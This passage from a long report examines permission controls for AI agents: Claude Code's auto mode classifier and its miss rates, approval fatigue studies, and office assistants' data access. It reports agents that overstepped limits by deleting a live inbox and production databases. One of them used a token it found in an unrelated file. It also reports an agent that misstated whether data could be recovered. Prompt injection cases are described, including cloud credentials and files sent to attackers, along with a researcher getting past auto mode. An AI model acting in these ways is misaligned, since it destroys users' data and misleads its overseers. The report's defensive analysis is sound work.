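Auto mode also nudges Claude to continue without stopping for clarifying questions, according to Anthropic's documentation. This weakens a check separate from permission prompts, because those questions give users a chance to correct a misunderstanding before it leads to a harmful command. In the February study, Claude asked such questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it.

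### The classifier's own error rates

Anthropic published three tests when it explained the design:

| Test | After the quick answer | After both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real actions by staff's agents | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 52 real cases of overreach | 6.6% | 17% |
| Dangerous actions missed, among 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

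The second stage cuts mistaken blocks to about a twentieth of the first stage's number, but the classifier misses more than twice as many dangerous actions. A company that cared only about safety would keep the first stage's quick answer and accept the interruptions. Anthropic judged that too many interruptions would drive people back to skipping the checks, which is plausible given how many were doing so.

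The 17% is also uncertain because it comes from only 52 cases, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or somebody had flagged it afterwards, so the test leaves out any harm that nobody noticed.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. This is hard to fix because people give vague instructions and expect the agent to fill in the details. Anthropic calls auto mode "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully, and says it shouldn't replace careful review on high-stakes infrastructure.

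### From an option to the default

Auto mode became available to all Claude Code users on 10 July 2026. From 14 August, it was the default for new sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans, though people who had already chosen another default could keep it. Customers on the Enterprise plan and people using Claude through cloud providers still had to turn it on, to give administrators time to review the change.

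On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default the following week for new sessions in most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. Many people who use those apps, which include Claude Cowork, can't read a shell command, so they are less able to judge a permission prompt but also less able to notice when the automatic check has made a mistake.

Auto mode has also become Claude Code's default on more plans. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), an independent guide, listed it as the starting mode on three plans in its August fact-check, and on every plan by 12 November. Anthropic's current documentation lists the same default, with two exceptions. Unattended runs and organisations using Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the American health privacy law, start in manual mode.

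Anthropic has also tightened some of the classifier's limits and loosened others. The first version had more than twenty block rules, and the documentation now lists more than forty kinds of blocked action. But the classifier used to restrict which branches the agent could push changes to, and it now allows nearly any branch of the project the agent is working on. These changes arrive in software updates, and many users will never read about them.

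Under the old default, each user decided, carefully or not, when to trust the agent with more autonomy. Now a new user's agent starts with that autonomy, justified by how the product has performed for other people in testing and in use. That record may be better evidence than one person's first fifty sessions, which will probably include few or no dangerous commands. But this depends on the classifier handling the new user's work about as well as it handled the work in Anthropic's tests.

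### The August evidence

To support the new default, Anthropic reported in its August post that users approved 97% of permission prompts. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented, and Anthropic infers that many people read plans but click through prompts.

That may be true, but people reject plans for all sorts of reasons, such as preferring a different design. At a permission prompt, they decide only whether one command may run, and most commands are harmless, so an attentive person would also approve nearly all of them. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that Cursor, a rival coding tool, has an automatic reviewer that blocks around 4% of the actions it checks. Software doesn't get tired, so fatigue can't explain why it approves the other 96% or so. To measure approval fatigue, researchers need to know which approvals were wrong.

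In one experiment, a research vendor had 1,053 paid testers do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study was about. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. No dangerous command ran. Anthropic also put the same commands through auto mode.

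The testers refused 143 of the commands (13.6%), and auto mode blocked 937 (89%). Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers had approved and allowed six that testers had refused. Both allowed the remaining 110, about one in ten. Testers refused about 17% of commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, though some of the drop may have come from people who click quickly and so reach their fiftieth prompt sooner.

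The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large to dismiss, although it probably exaggerates how careless programmers are with their own work. The testers had none of their own files at stake and could reasonably assume they wouldn't be allowed to do real damage. The people who approved each action in Yan's experiment stopped overreach at more than four times the testers' rate, though they saw fewer prompts and were reviewing everyday errands, which are easier to understand than shell commands. How well people review actions evidently depends a great deal on the setting, so 13.6% shouldn't be taken as a general estimate. The commands were also blatantly dangerous, so we can learn little from the study about borderline cases, where the classifier makes most of its known mistakes.

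Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

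The result is encouraging, but it can't show that auto mode caused the difference, because the comparison draws on real use, where people chose their own mode. Anthropic advises users to review high-stakes production changes personally. If they do, manual sessions will include more work on production systems, where serious harm is possible. Both figures are also shares of flagged sessions, so neither measures how often harm occurs in ordinary use. If the safety systems flag attempts that auto mode then blocks, those harmless sessions would lower auto mode's percentage further.

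Anthropic ran or paid for all of these studies and had a commercial interest in the outcome. It says teams using auto mode produce about 25% more finished code changes, though teams that adopt a new feature early may already have differed from other teams.

### Codex and Cursor

Cursor and OpenAI's Codex have made similar changes. Both offer an automatic reviewer called Auto-review, which is now the default for new users in Cursor.

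Cursor's reviewer can open files before it decides, so it can read a script that the agent is trying to run. Anthropic's classifier doesn't receive file contents that way. Its design gives an attacker fewer ways to influence the check, but the classifier can't always tell what a program will do. Only about 7% of chats with Cursor's agent lead to an interruption, according to Gomes and McPeak. They built their tests from about 12 hours of work by Cursor's own developers and from invented cases of serious harm. They also repeated cases to see whether the reviewer gave the same answer each time. Gomes and McPeak report how rarely the reviewer interrupts, but not how many dangerous actions it misses.

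Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare Claude Code with OpenAI's Codex. Testers ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each on the July 2026 versions of both products. None of the 720 attacks succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Without Auto-review, 19.03% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol, so the review cut successful attacks by about two-thirds.

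Auto mode contributed little to the Claude models' success, because only 0.09% of the attacks succeeded against them even with permission checks turned off. The test mostly compares how well the underlying models resist this particular set of attacks. OpenAI had also released a new version of Auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

### Independent tests and the case for limiting access

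The most critical independent test is from April, before Anthropic's later improvements. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 prompts in which the user's goal was clear but the scope or risk was not. For instance, a request to clean up old files might not specify which files. The agent's responses included 253 actions that changed something, and auto mode failed to block 81.0% of those it should have blocked.

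Part of the reason is that 36.8% of the actions were edits to files inside the project, which don't go through the classifier. Auto mode allows these edits on the assumption that serious damage comes from commands. In the test, though, agents that couldn't find the command they expected often edited a file to achieve the same effect.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did review. It blocked 29.7% of the actions it should have blocked and 31.9% of the acceptable ones, so its decisions on these prompts were no better than chance.

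Ji and colleagues say that their result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous cases, which are less common in ordinary work. It's hard to say how much less common, and this probably varies a lot between users. Someone who types "tidy this up" will encounter the problem more often than someone who writes precise instructions.

A command can do damage even when the user clearly asked for it. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes two cases in which auto mode allowed the command the user requested. One command deployed a project but also overwrote some of its source code, and the other updated a database but also deleted three tables. The researchers used a different classifier model from the one Anthropic ships, so the standard version might have given different results. Their own system first runs the command in a sandbox and gives the reviewer a short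 report of what changed. It blocked both commands, and the agent then found a safe way to do each job. The sandbox run added about half a second to each command the system allowed. This approach looks promising for commands that a sandbox can imitate, though it would help less with an email or a payment.

Deliberate attacks also remain a concern. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that in late August a security researcher got past auto mode in most test runs, though the number of runs was small.

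In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, Willison (2026) accepts that approval fatigue is real and that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He points out that it would still have let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the prompt injection results. He also doubts that any version of auto mode could stop a malicious software package that looks like a normal part of a project. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

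Anthropic has its own evidence for that preference. In a security exercise in February 2026, an employee received what looked like a routine request from a colleague and pasted the prompt it contained into Claude Code. The prompt told Claude to send the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, and Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. This was before auto mode, and the hard denial on data leaks might block the same attempt now. But Anthropic concluded that a classifier has little to detect when the user supplies the harmful instruction, and that only limits on the network and on which files the agent can open would have stopped the attempt.

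Users can run the sandbox and auto mode together. Auto mode's classifier handles some of the requests that would otherwise interrupt the user, and the sandbox limits what a command can reach if the classifier misses it. The new default turns on only the classifier, so users who also want to limit the agent's access still have to set that up.

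## Agents that damaged a live inbox and production databases

Between July 2025 and April 2026, three people reported that an agent had deleted live data, although each had given the agent written instructions meant to restrain it. The details of a fourth case, at Amazon, come mostly from unnamed employees and the company's reply. Such cases become public because something went wrong, so they can't show how often agents do damage. They are useful because the people involved explained what they had allowed and what they thought they had allowed.

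### The inbox that was too large

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, used OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and can act without waiting for a request. It had worked well for weeks on what she called a toy inbox. In February 2026, she asked it to check her real inbox too and suggest what to archive or delete. Her instruction ended with "don't action until I tell you to", according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

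The agent started deleting messages anyway. According to Krebs on Security (2026), Yue posted screenshots that show her ordering it to stop. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she had to run to the computer that hosted it and shut down its processes.

Yue blamed compaction. A language model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the agent's software shortens earlier text when a session nears that limit. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger this, and the shortened text left out her instruction to wait, while the agent could still delete mail. An instruction to "be proactive" may also have contributed. Yue had removed every one she could find in the agent's configuration files, but thought she might have missed one.

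The weeks of success were good evidence that the agent made sensible suggestions and waited when the instruction was still in its context. But the toy inbox never triggered compaction, so another month of the same test would probably not have exposed the problem. A copy of the full inbox would have been a better test, because it would have been just as large and losing it would have done no harm.

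The job also required only reading mail. If Yue had connected the agent through a login that couldn't delete mail, losing the instruction would have done little harm. Krebs on Security quotes James Wilson, a technology editor, who worries that many people install OpenClaw without isolating it from the rest of their computer. Isolation would protect the computer's files, but not an online mailbox if the agent still had the login.

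Accounts of the damage differ. Windows Central says the agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Summer Yue* page says only that it attempted to delete emails. *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that the researcher Kate Crawford said at a technology conference that the agent had deleted the entire inbox. None of these accounts says whether Yue got the messages back.

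Afterwards, the agent told Yue it had saved a "hard rule" in its memory that it must get explicit approval before acting. A saved rule may last longer than a chat message, but it is still a written instruction, and the agent's access hadn't changed. She called the episode a rookie mistake and said the toy inbox had made her overconfident.

### One database for testing and live use

Replit is a service where people describe an app and an agent writes and runs the code. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, had been building an app there for nine days when the agent deleted the app's production database. The database held 1,206 records of executives and nearly as many company profiles, according to SaaStr.

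The preview and live versions of the app shared a database, so the agent could change live data whenever it tested something. Lemkin had assumed the databases were separate, so he didn't realise he had given the agent access to a production system.

Lemkin had also declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the code, and repeated the order in eleven warnings in capital letters. Replit had no setting that could enforce a freeze, and the agent kept making changes. Before the deletion, Lemkin had plenty of evidence that the agent could build an app. He may also have had some evidence that it didn't reliably follow orders, if any of these changes came before the deletion, but SaaStr doesn't give their dates.

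The agent ran the destructive commands after some database queries returned nothing. When Lemkin questioned it, the agent said it had panicked (Fortune, 2025). That answer is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database, but he recovered the data manually. SaaStr calls this deception, but the agent had no access to Replit's documentation on backups, so it may have guessed wrong. Lemkin later told Fortune that he should have challenged the agent's claim.

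Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, said the deletion should never have been possible. He offered Lemkin a refund and promised an investigation, according to NDTV. Replit also began giving each app separate databases for development and live data. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* describes this change as being in beta. The agent now works on the development database by default, so emptying that database would leave the customer records intact.

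Separation still leaves some risk, because changes eventually have to reach the live app. Replit's current documentation warns that publishing some database changes takes careful planning to avoid downtime or data loss. But the danger now comes mainly when the user publishes an update, so they know when to review the changes.

Replit also promised a planning mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without letting it make any. SaaStr welcomed this but doubted that it would enforce a code freeze. SaaStr also recommends that agents start with minimal permissions and earn more by proving reliable, which is a form of graduated trust. But Lemkin needed separate databases more than he needed an agent with a good record. They would have protected his live data on the ninth day regardless of how the agent had performed on the first eight.

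### A token with more power than its owner knew

PocketOS makes software that car rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. In April 2026, its founder lost the company's production database to Cursor's agent, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. He published his account the next day, and Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, describes the following sequence:

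1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a test copy of the system, when it found that some login details didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems.
2. It needed a token, a string of characters that a program uses in place of a password. It found one in a file that had nothing to do with the task.
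3. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, but it could also delete production data.
4. The agent sent a single request to Railway's API, the interface through which programs give Railway commands. Railway carried it out immediately, without asking for confirmation.
5. The volume held the production database and its backups, so both disappeared.

The deletion took nine seconds. Nobody had decided to give this agent access to production, but it could read the project's files, and one of them contained a token that could delete the database. Read-only access to files can therefore become much wider access if the files contain a working password or token. The token also gave standing access, since it remained valid long after Crane had set up the domains.

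Crane trusted the arrangement mostly because of the products. He was paying for what he considered the best model available, Cursor advertised protection against destructive commands, and his project had written safety rules. He could not learn from any of this what the token could do.

The rules also had a gap. One rule, which the agent quoted afterwards, prohibited destructive commands in git, the version control program, unless the user asked for them. The agent admitted that deleting the volume violated this rule, but the rule didn't mention requests to a hosting company. Crane didn't know about this danger and so had no reason to write a rule against it.

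The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect cars, but the rental firms had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Railway later recovered the database, as Tom's Hardware also reports.

Railway's version differs from Crane's on what its tokens could do. Crane wrote that every Railway token had full power over an account. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says that narrower tokens existed, but concedes that Railway hadn't made it obvious which one to choose and that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access.

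Both may be partly right. The narrower tokens Abdelwahab describes limit a program to one workspace, project or environment, but he doesn't say they limit it to a particular kind of action, such as managing domains. A token limited to the production environment might therefore still have let a program delete the production database. Railway also offers finer permissions, but through a system designed for outside apps.

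Before the incident, Railway delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours but carried out deletions made through the API immediately. It now applies the delay to both, and to the deletion of backups. The delay limits every agent and person, whatever their record. It also doesn't rely on the user reading a prompt carefully, although somebody has to notice the deletion within the 48 hours. Somebody will probably notice if a whole database disappears, but this is less likely if an agent deletes only a few rows.

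Crane also wanted a confirmation step that an agent couldn't complete by itself, such as approval by text message. Asking the user to type "DELETE" wouldn't be enough, because an agent can type it too.

### Agent error or permission error

The Financial Times reported that Amazon's Kiro, an AI coding tool, was involved in a 13-hour interruption at AWS in December 2025. According to GeekWire's summary of the report, four people familiar with the matter said engineers had let Kiro make changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". A senior employee called such outages small but entirely foreseeable.

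Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of permissions attached to an account), and that any tool or manual action could have led to the same result. It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions, and that no customer had contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro requests authorisation by default and that the engineer's role had "broader permissions than expected".

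The newspaper also reported a second AI-related outage. Amazon denied that it affected AWS, and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that it had happened elsewhere in the company. DAPLab, a research lab at Columbia University, states as fact that Kiro caused the 13-hour outage, but the public evidence is inconclusive.

The two explanations of the December outage are compatible. If the newspaper's sources and Amazon are both right, Kiro made a bad choice and the role allowed that choice to take effect. In its statement, Amazon says the cause was not AI, but it doesn't say what Kiro did.

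The same is true of PocketOS, where the facts are clearer. Fixing either fault would have prevented the damage. The agent's request would have returned an error if the token had only been able to manage domains, and a more careful agent would have left the powerful token unused in its file.

Amazon is right that a person with too many permissions can also do damage. But organisations often give employees more access than they need, and this usually does no harm because the employees don't use it. Abdelwahab notes that an engineer knows the difference between "production" and "staging" even when the software treats them alike, but an agent may not. Excess permissions that were tolerable when only people had them can therefore be dangerous when an agent has them. Calling this user error is accurate, but it doesn't explain why the error has become more dangerous.

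Crawford uses the term "accountability laundering" for companies blaming an algorithm for their own failures. Amazon, which sells the agent Kiro to customers, instead blamed the person who set the permissions and said Kiro was not at fault.

The permission explanation is more useful, though, for deciding what to fix first. An administrator can check what a role or token allows before an agent uses it, but can't check every choice the agent might make. Amazon responded by requiring peer review for access to production. The Decoder reports that Amazon's AI tools previously had the same permissions as an operator and no such review. The Stack points out that Amazon didn't say who counts as a peer or whether the rule covers access for agents.

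In three of the four cases, the agent had wider permissions than the people responsible believed. Lemkin thought he had two databases, Crane thought his token was for domains, and the Amazon engineer's role was broader than expected. A clean record would not have corrected any of these beliefs, because an agent can work for months without using a permission nobody knows it has. Yue, the exception, evidently knew her agent could delete mail and relied on an instruction to stop it.

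Too much access can also magnify a mistake when a person makes the change. In March 2026, Fortune (2026) relayed a Financial Times report linking a series of outages on Amazon's shopping website to the company's AI tools. Amazon said that only one of the outages involved such a tool. An engineer had followed bad advice the tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki, and Amazon's systems then let the mistake have a "broader impact than it should have".

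### Copies, checks and recovery

In *Agentic Data Environments*, Ang, Huang and colleagues at Columbia think that making agents safer isn't enough without changing the systems around them. They point out that a tax agent that only reads records can give a wrong estimate, while one that files returns can submit a false legal document. The benefits of automation build up slowly over many successes, but one failure can be sudden and hard to reverse. They want the environment to limit the worst that can happen, because an agent that does very well on average can still cause a disaster.

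The evidence here goes against their further claim that one memorable failure puts people off automation more than it should. Lemkin described his experience as a step on a long journey, and many Claude Code users had chosen to turn off permission checks. If people don't become more cautious on their own, limits in the environment matter even more.

The researchers mainly propose branching, which gives the agent an isolated copy to work on. The copy shares unchanged data with the original and stores only the differences, so making one can be quick. The agent can try a repair there, and if the result is bad, the user discards the copy.

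The copy has to include everything the task depends on. Suppose an agent is running a Python program connected to a database. If the environment copies only the program, the program's changes still reach the live database. If the environment copies only the database, the program may keep using out-of-date information about how the data is organised.

Ang and colleagues tested five database products on work that required many such copies, and none finished it. In one 1,000-step experiment, Neon finished 3% because it limits how many copies can exist at once, and DoltgreSQL finished 17% before a two-hour limit. An early tool built by Ang's group, which copies files and running programs, saved the state of a file system of any size in 66 milliseconds, while a standard container took about 11 seconds to save two gigabytes.

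Those database results concern agents that try hundreds or thousands of alternatives. Lemkin needed only one separate database, which Replit began to provide within days of the deletion. Organisations can therefore separate test data from live data without waiting for better technology.

The second proposal, data flow control, checks a change before it takes effect. Ordinary access control limits who may use the data, but an agent with access can still enter false data. A data flow rule specifies where data may come from and where it may go. In the paper's example, an agent records business expenses from receipts. One rule requires every expense to come from a real receipt, and another limits the deduction for a meal to half its cost. The database applies the rules while it runs the agent's command, so an invented purchase never enters the accounts.

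The researchers found that these checks barely slowed standard test queries. When they asked GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether queries broke a simple rule, the models scored only 0.4 on a scale where 1 is perfect. The models saw only the first 100 results of each query, which put them at a disadvantage if the rule was about an average over all the results. Still, the database checks every row and gives the same answer each time.

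The PocketOS agent told the hosting company to delete the storage that held the database. A check inside the database would not have stopped this, because the agent never sent the database a command. Ang and colleagues want to extend the checks to an agent's tools and network requests, where a rule could have caught the deletion, but this is still a research goal.

If an agent does damage despite the copies and checks, people need a backup that the same agent can't delete, and they need to restore the data soon enough for it to be useful. PocketOS eventually got its bookings back, but its customers had already had to deal with Saturday's renters without them.

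An isolated copy also covers only the systems that an organisation controls. If an agent working in the copy sends an email or makes a payment through a real outside service, discarding the copy won't undo it. Ang and colleagues suggest that outside services could offer versions that agents can safely branch, or that agents could work with a simulation instead. The sender of a real email can follow it with a correction, but the recipient may already have read the original or acted on it.

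## Office assistants, from one chosen folder to shared company files

A programmer can copy a project, let an agent work on the copy and check the result. Office work is harder to isolate this way, because a budget draws on other people's spreadsheets and a client file may contain remarks meant for only two readers. Of two widely sold assistants, Claude Cowork starts with access to one folder, while Microsoft 365 Copilot starts with access to everything its user can already open.

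### One folder in a virtual machine

Claude Cowork, Anthropic's desktop agent, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs its own operating system inside the user's real computer. The user chooses a folder, and the virtual machine can access only that folder and Claude's settings folder on the real computer, while passwords stay outside the virtual machine.

The user can let the agent only read the files in the folder, read and change them without deleting any, or read, change and delete them. Blocking deletion prevents lost files, but the agent can still fill a spreadsheet with wrong figures. Employers can also limit which folders their staff may choose.

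Anthropic made this boundary stricter than Claude Code's because it doesn't expect office workers to judge commands. Its example is a line of code that deletes every temporary file in a folder. Asking an accountant to approve that line would interrupt their work without providing a real check. Anthropic therefore wanted a boundary that is always on and that users can't turn off with a click.

In the first version, the whole agent ran inside the virtual machine, so if the virtual machine failed to start, the agent couldn't help the user find out why. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside the virtual machine, but the agent still runs code inside it. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, since the virtual machine still limits which files and network addresses that code can reach.

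A good boundary around the folder doesn't guarantee that its contents stay there. In a case that an outside party reported to Anthropic, a file in the folder contained hidden instructions and a key to an attacker's Anthropic account. Claude followed the instructions, read other files in the folder and uploaded them to that account. The network filter allowed the upload because Cowork has to contact Anthropic's servers. Anthropic now blocks requests that don't carry the session's own credentials. Users can reduce this kind of risk by choosing a folder that doesn't mix sensitive files, such as payroll records, with attachments from strangers, which may contain hidden instructions.

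### Connectors, and tools that change later

Once the user adds a connector, the folder no longer limits what the agent can reach. Isolating the computer doesn't protect an online mailbox like Yue's, so the agent can access whatever the connector's login allows. Connectors on the user's own computer now also run outside the virtual machine, partly because some need to work with other programs there, such as a database. Anthropic treats these connectors like any other software users install and lets administrators decide which to allow.

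Approving a remote tool also gives a company less assurance than approving a local one. A company can read a local tool's code and keep the version it checked, but the operator of a remote tool can change what it does at any time. Anthropic keeps reviewing the connectors in its own directory and advises people to treat all others as untrusted and try them on fake data first. Such a trial may expose a tool that is already malicious, but it can't detect changes the operator makes later.

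Isolation also caused a problem for employers. Many companies run software on staff computers that watches for signs of an attack, but this software could not monitor activity inside the virtual machine where Claude ran. Security teams could see that Cowork was running but not what it was doing. Anthropic lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, which it concedes is not the same as live monitoring. Those logs matter for graduated trust because, without them, employers could judge the agent only by what its users happened to notice.

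### Copilot and the files nobody meant to share

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that searches a person's work email, chats and documents. *Is Copilot creepy?*, a post on Microsoft's user forum, describes asking it for the latest from a co-worker and getting a summary of that person's recent emails, chats and files. The post quotes Microsoft's documentation, which says Copilot shows people only data they already have permission to view.

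That rule works only if the permissions are right. Suppose that four years ago someone in personnel couldn't get a pay review to open for one manager, and shared it with the whole company to save time. It is still shared, but hardly anyone knew it existed or would have looked for it. If an employee now asks Copilot what a senior analyst earns, it may find the file in seconds.

Microsoft's *Building trustworthy AI* argues that agents expose existing permission problems faster rather than creating new ones. That is a fair account of whose settings were wrong, but badly shared files used to be protected in practice because they were hard to find, and Copilot removes that protection.

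Correcting old permissions takes time, so administrators also need ways to keep Copilot away from certain material. Office365ITPros' *Code Error Allowed Copilot Chat to Expose Confidential Information* (2026) recommends a setting that hides whole SharePoint sites (shared document stores) from Copilot. It also recommends a data loss prevention policy, a rule that makes Copilot skip any email or document with a particular label, such as "Confidential".

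Microsoft warns that a label on a whole site or team doesn't carry over to the items inside it, so if Copilot summarises chat messages from a team labelled "Confidential", the messages won't show that label.

### When Copilot read confidential email

On 21 January 2026, customers reported that Copilot was using emails labelled confidential, although their companies had set policies against it. Microsoft confirmed this in a service advisory on 3 February and blamed a code error that let Copilot pick up labelled items from the Sent Items and Drafts folders. Microsoft was rolling out a fix by 10 February. Office365ITPros then tested the fix with a confidential message about an invented "Project Bunny". Copilot replied that it could find an internal reference to the project but couldn't disclose the contents.

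Microsoft told ITPro that the user had written the emails, and that nobody gained access to information they weren't already authorised to see. But GMX quotes Microsoft as admitting to the BBC that Copilot should have excluded the protected content.

The affected companies had decided that people could read these emails but Copilot could not. For several weeks, the software let Copilot read them anyway. An employee could have asked Copilot for a project summary and pasted it into a message without realising that part of it came from a confidential draft. There is no public evidence that this happened, but it is the sort of leak the policy was meant to prevent. Office365ITPros questions how Microsoft's testing missed the fault, since Sent Items is an obvious place to look for confidential mail.

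### Microsoft's risk zones

Employees can also build agents of their own with Microsoft's tools, sometimes in minutes. Microsoft thinks that reviews lasting weeks can't keep up and that staff will work around them. It advises companies to stage deployment by sorting agents into three zones:

- **Low risk.** Employees build and use agents without asking anyone, but the platform limits what data the agents can reach and how widely people can share them.
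- **Medium risk.** Wider sharing, more sensitive data or more consequential actions trigger a review.
- **High risk.** Agents tied to core business systems are under deliberate control from the first day, and only the right people build them.

For example, a finance lead might build an agent that answers questions from her own notes on a client. The agent would be low risk while only she uses it. Sharing it with the whole department would require a review, and connecting it to the billing system would put it in the high-risk zone. Microsoft wants the platform to enforce these limits, since people can ignore a policy document.

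The zones sort agents by what they could damage, so an agent leaves the low-risk zone when someone wants to do more with it and a reviewer agrees, not just because it has worked well. The review comes at the right time, before the agent's audience or access grows. But Microsoft doesn't say what evidence the reviewer should ask for, such as a number of correct answers or a test with hostile files, so two reviewers could follow its advice and reach opposite decisions about the same agent.

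### Three people, one channel and a client's file

An agent in a shared channel has a harder job because its reply reaches several people at once. For example, a finance lead, a sales colleague and an outside contractor might be discussing a client that pays £240,000 a year when one of them asks the agent whether the firm can afford to give the client a 10% discount.

The client's file includes the contract, a project schedule and a costing sheet. The costing sheet lists the salaries of the three employees who work for the client. These total £198,000, so the firm keeps £42,000, and the discount would reduce that to £18,000. The finance lead can open everything, the colleague can open the contract and the schedule, and the contractor can open only the schedule.

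| Whose permissions the agent uses | If the finance lead asks | If the contractor asks | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The asker's | A full answer, which the others may also read | An answer from the schedule alone | Somebody has to check what gets posted |
| Its own, including the costing sheet | A full answer | A full answer | The contractor learns what the file system would refuse |
| Its own, without the costing sheet | An answer without the costs | An answer without the costs | The finance lead has to ask elsewhere |
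| Only what all three may see | An answer from the schedule alone | The same | The agent is no use for this question |

When people add Microsoft's Copilot to a group chat in Teams, a feature in public preview, it uses the permissions of the person who asks the question. If the answer draws on a source that some members can't open, the asker sees the answer privately first and can approve or reject it. If the asker rejects it, the others get a message that Copilot couldn't share a response.

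The finance lead would get a useful answer and a chance to notice the salaries. But the preview is another permission prompt, with the usual risk of approval fatigue, and Microsoft doesn't describe a way to remove one line and post the rest. If the colleague asks instead, the agent can see the £240,000 fee but not the costs, and may tell him the discount looks affordable. An agent with too little access can give a wrong answer, which is worse than no answer if he then promises the discount.

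**The agent's own permissions.** Claude Tag, which Anthropic released for the messaging service Slack in June 2026, uses its own permissions in channels. An administrator decides what the agent can reach in each channel, and Anthropic says that this never changes based on who asked. Anthropic's *Agent identity in Claude Tag* (2026) acknowledges that someone without access to a code repository can therefore ask Claude to read it if the channel's settings allow. The contractor could learn about the salaries in the same way.

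The administrator could instead limit the channel's access to what its least privileged member can access. The finance lead would then have to ask for anything beyond that in a direct message, where Claude uses her own account. This is probably the best option in practice, though it depends on her remembering who is in the channel.

By default, Anthropic lets anyone in a connected Slack workspace address Claude in channels, even without a Claude account. A company can limit this to people in its Claude organisation, which could stop the contractor from asking, but he could still read what Claude tells everyone else.

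Claude's "own" access may also be somebody's personal access. According to Tenable's *Understanding Claude Tag's access model in Slack* (2026), connectors such as Google Drive reuse the login of the administrator or owner who set them up. Unless that person creates a separate account for the connector, junior staff in a channel might be directing an agent that can see the files a senior administrator can see. Tenable sells security software, but it discussed its analysis with Anthropic before publishing. It concludes that inviting someone to a Slack channel is now a decision about access, and that companies should review a channel's members and its agent's permissions together.

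A shared agent can be limited to information that everyone present may see. Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, published by the network company Cloudflare, calls this the conservative choice and accepts that it makes the agent less useful. In the example, the presence of one contractor means the agent can give two employees only a project schedule. Removing him would make the agent more useful again, so people would have a reason to leave contractors out of channels where they need to be.

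It isn't fully safe either, because a channel's audience includes people who join later, and they can usually scroll back and read earlier answers. An agent that considered only the people present when it replied would overlook them. Silverlock adds that software sometimes saves an answer to reuse it. If it prepares an answer with one person's permissions and then gives the saved copy to another, it bypasses the check.

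### Mixing the approaches

Anthropic has already combined the first two approaches. In June it argued that a channel could "never become a side door into someone’s private documents" because Claude Tag used no personal logins in channels. It has since let people use their own connectors in channels, although another page of its documentation still says that channels don't use personal connectors.

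Anthropic limits this in several ways. Claude uses the person's connectors only for her own requests, and asks her first. She can choose to review every result before it appears in the channel, or only those that an automatic check flags as sensitive. The check looks for pay records, among other things, so it might well flag the costing sheet. But it doesn't test whether the other people in the channel have the same access, so it might not flag a sales forecast that the contractor shouldn't see.

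Anthropic also plans an option under which Claude acts only if both the channel's settings and the asker's permissions allow it. This would stop the contractor from using the agent to reach the costing sheet. As described, it would not stop him from reading the reply when the finance lead asks, because the second check applies only to the person asking.

Silverlock suggests labeling every document, search result and saved answer with who may see it. The software would check these labels against people's permissions before the material reaches the model, and again before a reply goes out. In *Making Your Data Ready for Agentic AI* (2026), Sadalage and Chandrasekaran likewise propose that a company reject any stored passage of text that lacks a record of who may access it.

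The difficulty comes in the middle, when a model may turn six documents into two sentences without labels showing which document contributed which words. Treating the whole reply as restricted is safe, but brings back the problem of an agent that can't answer. Silverlock knows of no widely deployed system that handles every step.

### Whether the model can leave out the salaries

It would be easier to give the model the whole file and trust it to be discreet. *CI-Work* (Fu, Qin and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach with 125 simulated office tasks. In each, an agent searched through emails, meeting notes and similar material, then wrote to a manager, a subordinate, a peer, another part of the company or an outsider. The material normally included four items the recipient needed and four the agent was supposed to keep private.

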